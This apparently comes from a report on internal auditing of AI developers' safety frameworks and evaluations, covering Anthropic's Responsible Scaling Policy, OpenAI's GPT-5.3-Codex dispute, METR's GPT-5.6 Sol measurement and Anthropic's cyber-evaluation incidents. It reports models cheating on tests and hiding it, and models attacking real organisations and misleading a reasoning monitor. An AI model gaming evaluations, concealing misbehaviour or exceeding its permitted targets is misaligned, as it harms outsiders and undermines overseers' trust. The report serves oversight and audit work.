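Critics of this approach can point out that guessed probabilities can justify almost any ranking. Nobody has a record of AI-enabled catastrophes from which to calculate a yearly rate. If the possible loss is large enough, a chief audit executive who cares about AI safety can choose a probability that ranks the risk first, and one who prefers financial audits can choose a probability that ranks it last. If the loss scale has no ceiling, an auditor can also inflate the loss estimate, for example to $10 trillion.

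The objection is sound, but it applies equally to the ordinary scores. A likelihood rating of 1 is also a guess about a rare event, but a less visible one, because the reader sees the number and not the assumption behind it. Auditors can make their guess open to challenge by reporting the probability at which the ranking would change, which in the table was once in 10,000 years. A director who doesn't know the exact risk may still be confident that it is greater than that. If the ranking changes within the range of probabilities that informed people find plausible, the chief audit executive has to present the ranking as a judgement and let the board decide.

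Auditors can set a minimum audit frequency without estimating the probability of a failure. They only need to decide whether a failure could be catastrophic, which people can debate using evidence. But an ambitious department head might describe a catastrophe arising from almost any activity, so the auditors need to limit which scenarios count. They also need to reserve some time for financial and legal work that the law or the company's survival requires. This part of the plan requires judgement whatever method they use.

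### The three ranking inputs

Three ratings can then replace the single score, and none of them is a probability:

- **Worst credible harm** is the largest damage that could follow if the controls in an area failed. The auditors record it as an amount or a number of people, without a ceiling, and include harm to outsiders. "Credible" means that they can describe each step from the failure to the harm and give a reason to think it possible, such as a past accident, a near miss or a test result.
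- **Speed of change** is how quickly the conclusions of an audit go out of date. The auditors ask how often the systems, the people in charge and the threats change, and answer in weeks, months or years. A fast-changing area needs shorter intervals between audits, or continuous auditing.
- **Assurance already in place** is the evidence that somebody has recently tested the controls and found out whether they work. Strong assurance comes from people independent of the area, covers the control that matters, and includes a check that old findings are fixed. Partial assurance lacks at least one of these, and an area with none has only its managers' word.

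The worst credible harm determines whether the minimum audit frequency applies, and the speed of change determines the interval beyond that minimum. Auditors use the assurance already in place to decide where their own work would add most and what to examine.

Texas City in early 2005 would have rated very high on worst credible harm. The site had suffered 23 deaths in 30 years, and most of the steps towards an explosion had already occurred in eight earlier releases of flammable material from the same stack. The equipment deteriorated over years, but budgets and leadership changed much faster, so an audit's conclusions about management could be out of date within months. Despite the number of reports, assurance was partial at best, because the auditors were mostly BP's own staff, they had little time, and the refinery decided when it had dealt with their findings. On these ratings, process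 safety would have been near the top of BP's audit plan while its managers were celebrating the injury rate.

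## Turning safety commitments into audit tests: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex

BP's auditors sometimes softened apparent breaches into suggestions, and vague rules make that easier. At an AI developer, many of the rules come from a safety framework that the company wrote for itself. Some set a duty and a date. Others depend on words such as "significant" or "adequate", so two honest readers can disagree about whether the company has complied. The auditors therefore have to turn each rule into a test before they examine what anyone did.

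### Splitting a commitment into five parts

The auditors ask who must act, what triggers the duty, what action it requires, what the deadline is, and what evidence would show that somebody acted. If the framework doesn't answer one of these questions, its owner answers in writing, and the auditors date the answer before they look at the records. Otherwise, an owner who knows that staff finished on 9 May may decide that the deadline was mid-May. The full set of answers becomes the criteria for any later finding.

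Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, contains both kinds of sentence. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report, a public account of its models' dangers and safeguards, every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis when it determines that a model it uses internally could pose much greater risks than those it has already publicly analysed. This second duty covers risks from misaligned models and from models that automate AI research.

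| Part | Regular Risk Report | Analysis of an internal model |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Staff experts draft it; the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it | Anthropic, with no named person for the determination |
| Trigger | Publication of the previous report | Anthropic determines that the model's risks "significantly exceed" those already analysed |
| Action | Publish a report that is complete up to a date at most 30 days earlier | Publish an analysis of the model's risks |
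| Deadline | Six months after the previous report | 30 days after the determination |
| Evidence | Publication dates, coverage date, approval records | A dated record of the determination; publication date |

### A commitment with a date

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 alongside version 3.0 of the policy. If it did so on 24 February, when that version took effect, the next report was due by 24 August. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company published it on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. That was ten days before that deadline and 30 days after the end of the period covered, the longest gap permitted.

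Anthropic had added the 30-day allowance to its policy only on 8 July. Under the earlier wording, the August report would have had to include any model released by the day of publication, so an auditor with an old copy of the policy might report a breach that never happened. Anthropic made the change so that staff could write a more thorough report without having to incorporate last-minute developments. However, a model released just after one coverage date could go almost seven months before a regular report covers it. Anthropic would have to analyse it sooner only if it judged the model significantly more capable than those it had already analysed.

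Checking the dates takes an hour and gives a yes-or-no answer. It doesn't test the quality of the report, so a thin one published on the same day would also have passed.

### A commitment that rests on judgement

The 30-day rule for internal models is less exact, because the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes its determination. The policy contains no measure of "significantly" and no date by which somebody must decide, so if nobody decides, the 30 days never start.

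Outsiders have already argued over this rule. The blog post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* compares the dates for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic began using internally on 24 February 2026. The company published its risk analysis 42 days later, on 7 April. Version 3.0 had a similar 30-day rule, so the analysis was late if Anthropic determined before 8 March that the model qualified. It was on time if Anthropic decided later, and no deadline applied if it concluded that the model did not qualify. Anthropic rated the misalignment risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", which leaves unclear whether the increase was significant.

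The blogger leaves the 30-day question open but thinks Anthropic probably broke another rule, which required the analysis as soon as it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model. Partner companies had been using Mythos for several weeks before 7 April. It is hard to say whether that was a public deployment, because Anthropic had not defined the term, and version 3.4 still doesn't. All this is inferred from published documents. An internal auditor could answer the 30-day question by finding the dated record of the determination or establishing that none exists.

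With no fixed standard for "significantly", the auditors test how the company reached its decision:

- Did somebody decide before staff first used the model?
- Which test results did that person have?
- Do the written reasons address the policy's wording, or only conclude that the model seemed safe?
- Did anyone object, and who answered the objection?
- Did the company treat similar models in the same way?

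Suppose staff began using a model on 1 June and the first document to mention the 30-day rule dates from 20 July. The auditors can report that nobody made the decision for seven weeks, and they don't have to judge whether the model was dangerous to do so. They would probably recommend that no model go into internal use until somebody has recorded the decision. The natural place to record it would be the section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on the company's review before internal deployment.

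A complete record can still support a poor decision, and an auditor who checks only dates and signatures might miss the problem. Anthropic's February report argued that catastrophic risk from the company's models automating research was very low. METR, the evaluation organisation that also works inside OpenAI, examined the reasoning in part of the report, with access to some non-public material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

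### The lapses Anthropic has disclosed

In October 2024, about a year after first publishing the policy, Anthropic reported four ways it had fallen short of it. It had completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced the autonomy tasks specified in the policy without updating the policy, although it considered the wording ambiguous. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, the evaluations were not designed to show the safety margin the policy described.

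Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It responded to the late evaluations by extending the interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. That may have been sensible, and Anthropic said the delay had improved the results, but the change also meant that a similar delay would no longer count as a lapse. An auditor would ask why staff missed the date and, separately, whether the company had good evidence for the longer interval. Anthropic also concluded that it needed to track its compliance better, and a follow-up audit could test whether it had done so.

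Anthropic disclosed a far more serious failure in August 2026. According to Constantin, its classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to rate a model's answers, and most could also hold open-ended conversations with it. About 50,000 people generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. A software flag for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so the traffic never reached a reviewer.

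Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search the messages people had sent, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest were deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. This suggests that serious misuse was rare, although the count excludes any misuse that Sonnet 5 missed.

The policy's change history shows that since October 2024, Anthropic had allowed lighter safeguards for safety testing and "sufficiently trusted users", provided that it combined access controls with monitoring. An auditor would test against this rule by asking whether people vetted by outside vendors counted as sufficiently trusted, and what monitoring remained once the logging was off. The second question is easier to settle, because it seems unlikely that adequate monitoring remained.

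The auditors could have found the fault without deciding whom to trust. They would list every route by which people outside the company reach a model, send a harmless message designed to trigger the classifier through each one, and check whether the system blocked and logged it. Anthropic's product tests could all have passed while the contractor platforms failed, because those tests might not cover the contractors' route.

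*Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by thezvi, lists other events from the same disclosure, including agents that ran unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources, and training directly on misaligned behaviour. These events are not automatically breaches, so the auditors would have to match each one to a commitment. If no commitment covers an event, they should tell the board that the policy has a gap.

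### What changed with version 3.0

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to not training or deploying models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* also required prompt interim measures if the company could not put the required safeguards in place immediately. An auditor could check whether a model had the safeguards required for its capabilities and, if it didn't, whether the company had stopped training or deploying it.

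Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the industry, and the company no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other developers don't. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. It still commits to delay in some cases, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own. An auditor can test how Anthropic reached that view of its competitors, but can no longer assume that a missing safeguard alone requires a pause.

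The rewrite gave auditors more procedures to test. Besides the Risk Reports, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with dated goals that it describes as public targets and not hard commitments, some of them quite testable. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* page records a goal from February 2026 to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. By 1 January 2027, the method had to match or exceed the collective results of the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026, after comparing the method with bounties that ran from 20 April to 11 September. An auditor would read the comparison and ask whether those five months fairly represented what all the outside participants could do.

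Anthropic must also keep its practices in line with the safeguards its Risk Reports describe, or else track and report noteworthy changes. The company can weaken a safeguard and still comply if it reports the change and makes a strong attempt to keep a lasting change from adding much risk. The classifiers were off for contractors when the February report came out, so the auditors would also compare the report's description of the classifiers with the traffic they actually covered. An inaccurate description would be a separate fault from an unreported later change.

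Critics disagree about whether the exchange was worthwhile. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change it at any time. GovAI, an AI governance research group, is more favourable in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It values the new reports and prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but it notes that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting. That last point matters most for an audit unit, because internal auditors can see the records behind what the company publishes.

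### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bars the company from releasing a model rated High in a risk area before putting safeguards in place. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, according to the launch's safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out because the model had met the company's thresholds on all three of its cyber evaluations.

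*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without all the safeguards its framework required. The framework calls for protection against a High-cyber model that acts against its developers, for example by deceiving them, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The cyber safeguards in the system card dealt with human misuse. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, took action against accounts and limited some functions to trusted users.

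The allegation had legal weight because of California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and bars misleading statements about their compliance. It covers catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Developers choose most of the commitments in their frameworks, but violating them can cost millions of dollars.

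OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. In its view, the extra safeguards apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said the system card had clarified the intent. It also said the model had not shown such autonomy, based on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the text ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

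The system card contains evidence both for and against long-range autonomy. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, against 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI wrote that the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the multi-stage challenges in a test by the security lab Irregular. OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on proxies and did not apply the further safeguards, although it had applied the cyber safeguards when it could not rule out High cyber capability. There may have been a good reason for treating the two uncertainties differently, and an auditor would look for one written before the release.

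No public ruling appears to have settled the matter. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Calvin and the Midas Project's founder raised a similar objection about a model in internal use. They thought the model met the framework's definition of Critical, the level above High.

Splitting the commitment into five parts shows how narrow the February dispute was. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had to add safeguards against misalignment by the release. They disagreed about the trigger, and so about what evidence was needed. If auditors had prepared the test a month earlier, they would have found that the sentence had two readings and asked the framework's owner to choose one.

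If the owner had chosen the Midas Project's reading, the release record would have needed proof that the safeguards were working. Choosing OpenAI's reading would have required an amendment to the framework stating that both conditions must hold, approved and published before launch. The company would also have had to define long-range autonomy for this purpose by naming the proxy tests, the passing score, and the person who would decide borderline cases. On release day, the auditors could then have checked the result against the amended text without deciding which reading was wiser.

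If the owner had not decided by the launch date, the auditors should have tested against the stricter reading. The company can keep a drafting error from delaying a release, which a product manager could fairly object to, by openly correcting the text, and it has a strong incentive to do so in time.

Agreed criteria would have settled whether OpenAI followed its own rule. Critics might still have thought the amended rule too weak, and a court could still disagree with the company about what the law requires. But nobody would have needed to ask whether OpenAI had reinterpreted its policy to fit a launch.

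### Auditing a framework that management can rewrite

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The table lists the changes since May 2025 that would alter an auditor's tests.

| Version | In force from | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | The security standard no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders |
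| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Company plans separate from industry recommendations; Risk Reports and Roadmap begin |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some directors, may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; new rules for analyses between reports |
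| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Reports may stop 30 days before publication; at least 200 employees, instead of all regular-clearance staff, must receive the full text |

The audit unit should keep its own dated copy of every version of the policy and test each action against the one in force that day. Work that lasts for months may fall under several versions. The contractor lapse ran through at least versions 2.2 and 3.0, so the auditors would have to split the period and reach a conclusion on each part.

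They would also test each revision. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences. The auditors would check board minutes, correspondence with the trust, and the date the website changed. They should also compare the old and new texts, because management writes the summary of changes. For version 3.1, Anthropic described the changes on its website as two clarifications that did not significantly alter the substance, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to how it defines the research threshold.

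Auditors should look hardest at a change that relaxes a rule shortly before the company would have had to meet it. Version 2.2 narrowed the security standard in the same month that Anthropic first deployed models under its stricter safeguards. The company reasoned that misuse by many people through a jailbreak was more likely than theft by the few employees capable of it. The argument may be sound, and the timing doesn't prove a bad motive, but the directors should know about the timing when they vote. The auditors can report every relaxation to the board, with its date and any pending decision it affected, and let the board approve or reject it.

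Auditors also need to know which text has legal force. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and handles SB 53's specific definitions in separate compliance frameworks, so a breach of the policy is not automatically a breach of those frameworks, or vice versa.

The Responsible Scaling Officer's position deserves its own test because the same person proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves releases and receives reports of possible breaches. Anthropic limits this concentration of duties by letting staff report to an executive who is not under the officer, or to a board member if the complaint is about the officer. The auditors could read a sample of reports and check whether the quarterly summaries to the board included each one.

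Anthropic must also commission a third-party review roughly once a year of whether it followed its main procedural commitments, though not of whether the outcomes were good. Homewood and colleagues (2025), in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, argue that such reviews can improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but that they cost money and carry risks to reputation and information security. An internal audit unit could make the reviews cheaper and more reliable by keeping the dated versions of the policy, the agreed interpretations of it and the decision records that reviewers need. It can also work between reviews, when most of the policy's revisions happen.

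### Rating compliance with the safety framework

**Worst credible harm** is very high. If a company misreads or quietly relaxes its framework, a model could reach the public without protection against mass-casualty misuse. Several conditions for such harm were already present together in the contractor lapse: a capable model, inactive classifiers, poorly vetted users and no logs.

Safety commitments change every few weeks or months. Anthropic issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in four and a half months, so an audit against one version could be out of date before the report reached the board.

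Existing assurance is partial. Anthropic has its own internal review, a yearly procedural review and METR's assessment of part of a Risk Report. None of OpenAI's four outside assessors is assigned to check whether the company followed its framework. An audit unit would do best to agree on the criteria with each framework's owner first, then check the current version of the framework before every major release.

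## Can the evaluations be trusted? METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Staff use evaluations to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which the safety framework requires stronger protection. A signed evaluation report dated before the release would show auditors that the company followed its procedure, but the result could still be wrong, for example because staff tested an earlier version of the model or the test contained errors.

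### What auditors can check without redoing the science

Few auditors could judge whether a model can help build a biological weapon, but they can examine how the evaluators reached their answer, much as an accountant can check a stock count without knowing how to make the goods.

The auditors start by comparing the version of the model in the test log with the version that customers use, because developers often keep training a model after the first tests. If the two differ, somebody should have recorded what changed and why the old result still holds. The auditors also look at how hard the evaluators tried to draw out the model's abilities, including which tools and how many attempts they gave it, because a model with one attempt and no tools can look harmless. Anthropic reported in 2024 that too little effort of this kind was one of its lapses.

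Evaluators should write down what counts as a success, and which result would cross the threshold, before the first run. Otherwise they can pick whichever rule gives the convenient answer. They should also log every run, including crashed and discarded ones. Auditors can compare this log with the records of computing time, and a large gap suggests that someone ran tests without reporting them.

Whoever decides whether a threshold can be ruled out should not lose a bonus or a launch date if they decide it can't. Somebody outside the team should also be able to repeat a small part of the evaluation from the written instructions and get a similar result. If they can't, the original result may have depended on settings that nobody wrote down.

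### Three measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, and published its findings on 26 June. It tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes skilled people, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). If a model completes nearly all one-hour tasks, half of the ten-hour tasks and few of the forty-hour ones, its horizon is ten hours.

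GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids instead of solving the problem. In one task the model obtained information about the hidden tests that would grade its work, and in another it found code containing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR's estimate therefore depended on how it counted the attempts that involved cheating.

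| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given; beyond the test's reliable range |

None of the three ways of scoring cheating attempts works well. A model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can make the model look weaker than it is. Counting it as a success treats finding the answer as the same as doing the work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which explains why the interval is so wide. Its upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust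 measurement.

METR had its scoring rule before it started testing, so it could have published only the 11.3-hour estimate and still passed an auditor's check that the rule was fixed in advance. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that this estimate would have put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A fixed rule stops evaluators from choosing a convenient one afterwards, but it may not suit a model that behaves in a new way. The auditors should therefore also ask for the result under every other reasonable rule. In METR's case, the highest estimate was more than 20 times the lowest.

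Repeating the test might not settle the matter either. METR thinks the wording of the tasks and the surrounding instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another team could get a different figure with slightly different instructions.

### What the board should be told

The directors need to know that the test produced no usable number, and what the company relied on instead. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. It did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based these judgments on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

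OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) goes further and puts the model below the High threshold, which is lower than Critical. METR's conclusion about Critical doesn't support that claim, so the auditors would ask for separate evidence. Their note to the directors might read:

METR could not measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete. Its estimates run from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it counts cheating. It believes the model is below the Critical threshold, partly because of scores we gave it. We have not yet seen enough evidence that the model is below High.

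The uncertainty matters most when a threshold falls between the estimates. If a framework required stronger safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours, METR's standard estimate would be below that level and the estimate that excludes the cheating attempts would be above it. The company could apply the safeguards anyway, as OpenAI did when it could not rule out High cyber capability in GPT-5.3-Codex, or postpone the release until it had a better test, but it should not average the two estimates.

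The board should hear about the cheating as well as its effect on the score. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's bad behaviour, including attempts to conceal it, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. But METR would worry if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell whether a model is behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour, and an internal audit unit with expert help could have that access.

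METR's independence was limited because OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR understood that they would check only for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. OpenAI's auditors should record it as partial assurance on their assurance map.

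### When the test itself is wrong

Even an honest model gets a misleading score if the tasks are faulty. SWE-bench Pro is a set of programming tasks taken from real software projects, 731 of them public. A model receives a description of a change to the software, and its solution has to pass hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for an older test. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July, after the audit in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* led it to estimate that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken.

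An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decisions, classing 200 as broken, or 27.4 percent of the public set. Five experienced software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required details that were not in the task description. Others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass.

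The best models had gone from passing 23.3 percent of the public tasks to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, even a model that solved every sound task must have passed about 75 broken ones to reach 80.3 percent. Some of those passes may have been legitimate, but an evaluator can't read the whole score as programming ability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

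OpenAI's method would also concern an auditor, because the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag received no closer review. The true share of broken tasks could therefore be higher than OpenAI's figure. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reports a separate audit of the whole set that found 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable. "Unsolvable" is a narrower category than "broken", so the two results may be compatible. An auditor could check whether the filter missed broken tasks by asking engineers to solve a random sample of the unflagged ones.

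### When staff judgement rules out a threshold

If the tests are inconclusive, people have to decide. OpenAI's view that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy, for example, rested partly on the judgement of its internal experts.

Auditors can test that kind of evidence too. They would ask for each expert's written opinion, dated before the release and preferably before the experts met, because people often defer to the most senior person. They would check which results each expert had seen and whether anyone disagreed. If the same experts had predicted what earlier models would be unable to do, the auditors could count how often they were right. They could also ask qualified staff who had no part in the launch for their opinion.

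Staff estimates can differ greatly from other measures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal Slack polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR found from benchmark scores that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Both figures could be right, because employees can finish their own tasks faster without speeding up everything else that a new model requires. If a threshold concerns the acceleration of AI research, the company should decide in advance which measure counts.

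Anthropic has such a threshold, and outsiders doubt that its models are still below it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees with the company that its models as of 15 July posed low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks, based on the latest evidence, that the threshold has been crossed.

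Much of that evidence is secret. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so that other developers could not use it to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and said the company would publish its own analysis.

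McCandlish is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes, and the company's Risk Reports need his approval. Even without thinking him biased, an auditor could recommend that someone with less to gain from the company's growth also review the decision. Internal auditors could read the unredacted evidence and tell the board whether it supports the company's conclusion.

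### How Anthropic's tests reached real companies

A faulty evaluation can also do direct harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that the company's models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies inside a sealed environment built by Irregular, an outside contractor. Anthropic told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models ran without the usual safeguards against cyber misuse because the tests were meant to measure what they could do, so the sealed environment was the main protection for everybody outside it.

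In the most serious case, a model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and took login details and data. Another model published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 real systems. The third model broke into one company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

A simple check would have been enough to find the open connection. Before each series of tests, someone could have tried to reach a harmless outside address from inside the environment and saved the result. Anthropic attributed the error to a misunderstanding with its contractor, so an auditor would also look for the document that assigned this check. If there wasn't one, each side could reasonably have thought the other was doing it.

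The approval process should then have required that result. Evaluations take place before the deployment gate, so a test of hacking ability needs its own gate. The person who approves the test should see proof of isolation, the list of permitted targets, and the name of whoever will watch the run and can stop it.

Review of the completed runs also failed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The three incidents involved six runs out of the 141,006 that Anthropic later examined. A random sample of 1 percent would have had about a 6 percent chance of including any of them, and even a 10 percent sample would have missed all six more than half the time. It would have been better to search the network records of every run for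 outside connections and have people read the runs that had them.

Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations and began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic identified the incidents on 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The earliest incident dated from April. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar objected that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

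### The fourth case and the revised explanation

The review was incomplete. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Auditors call this a completeness problem. Before they search a set of records, they check it against an independent list, such as the contractor's invoices or the log of computing jobs, to make sure nothing is missing.

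Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, and Claude's review of those found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is much better evidence than the first search provided, but an auditor would still want people to check a sample of the transcripts Claude had cleared. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the case of the harmful software package, because the model's claim to be in a simulation also misled the monitor.

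Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models had discounted evidence that they were on the real internet, which it called biased reasoning, and had pursued their task recklessly. It said it should not have relied only on what Claude had written about its own beliefs. The auditors should therefore mark any cause identified within days as provisional and set a date to review it.

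Closing the open connection is enough only if it was the sole cause. In a later simulation, the model that had published the package took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Even the model that had stopped on its own usually continued its attack when Anthropic reran parts of the incident. So a company can't count on a model to notice that a target is real and withdraw.

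### Following up the corrective steps

In its post of 31 August, Anthropic said it had paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones. It had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and moved high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation. External evaluations resumed once the partners that test models with reduced cyber safeguards had new practices to follow. An auditor would test the main changes after they had been in use for a few months.

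| Anthropic's step | What an auditor would ask for |
|---|---|
| Confirm before every evaluation that the environment is isolated | A dated result for every evaluation since the restart, matched to an independent list of runs |
| Confirm that each task has a solution | The record of how somebody established this |
| Tell the model which targets and actions are allowed, as instructions | The instructions used in a sample of tests |
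| Block escape attempts as they happen, end the run and alert a person | The result of a harmless staged attempt, including how long the person took to respond |
| Ask outside partners to commit to the same practices | Commitments from every partner, and proof that someone checked what a sample of them actually do |
| Keep some training environments paused until staff have reviewed them | The review that preceded each restart |

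Checking that each task has a solution is especially important in hacking tests. Anthropic found that when a model can't complete its task, it often looks for another way, which may take it outside the permitted area. A broken hacking task can therefore lead the model to attack somebody, which is more serious than the distorted score that a broken task causes in SWE-bench Pro.

The auditors would also read a sample of alerts that staff had dismissed. Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use longer.

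### Rating the evaluation process

**Worst credible harm** is very high. An evaluation that misses a dangerous ability can lead a company to release a model without the safeguards it needs, and people could die. The tests can also harm outsiders directly, as Anthropic's did.

The evaluation process changes within weeks or months. New models can make a test useless, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, and OpenAI's endorsement of SWE-bench Pro lasted about five months. A yearly audit of the methods would be too slow on its own. It would also take a check that the test environment is isolated before every cyber test, and a check of the evidence before every major release.

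Existing assurance is partial. METR has examined both companies' models, but under terms that restricted what it could publish. For example, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it removed nothing. METR has since agreed to investigate the four incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff. Until it reports, the public evidence about what caused the incidents comes mainly from Anthropic.

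## Who may release a model? OpenAI's decisions on GPT-6 Astra

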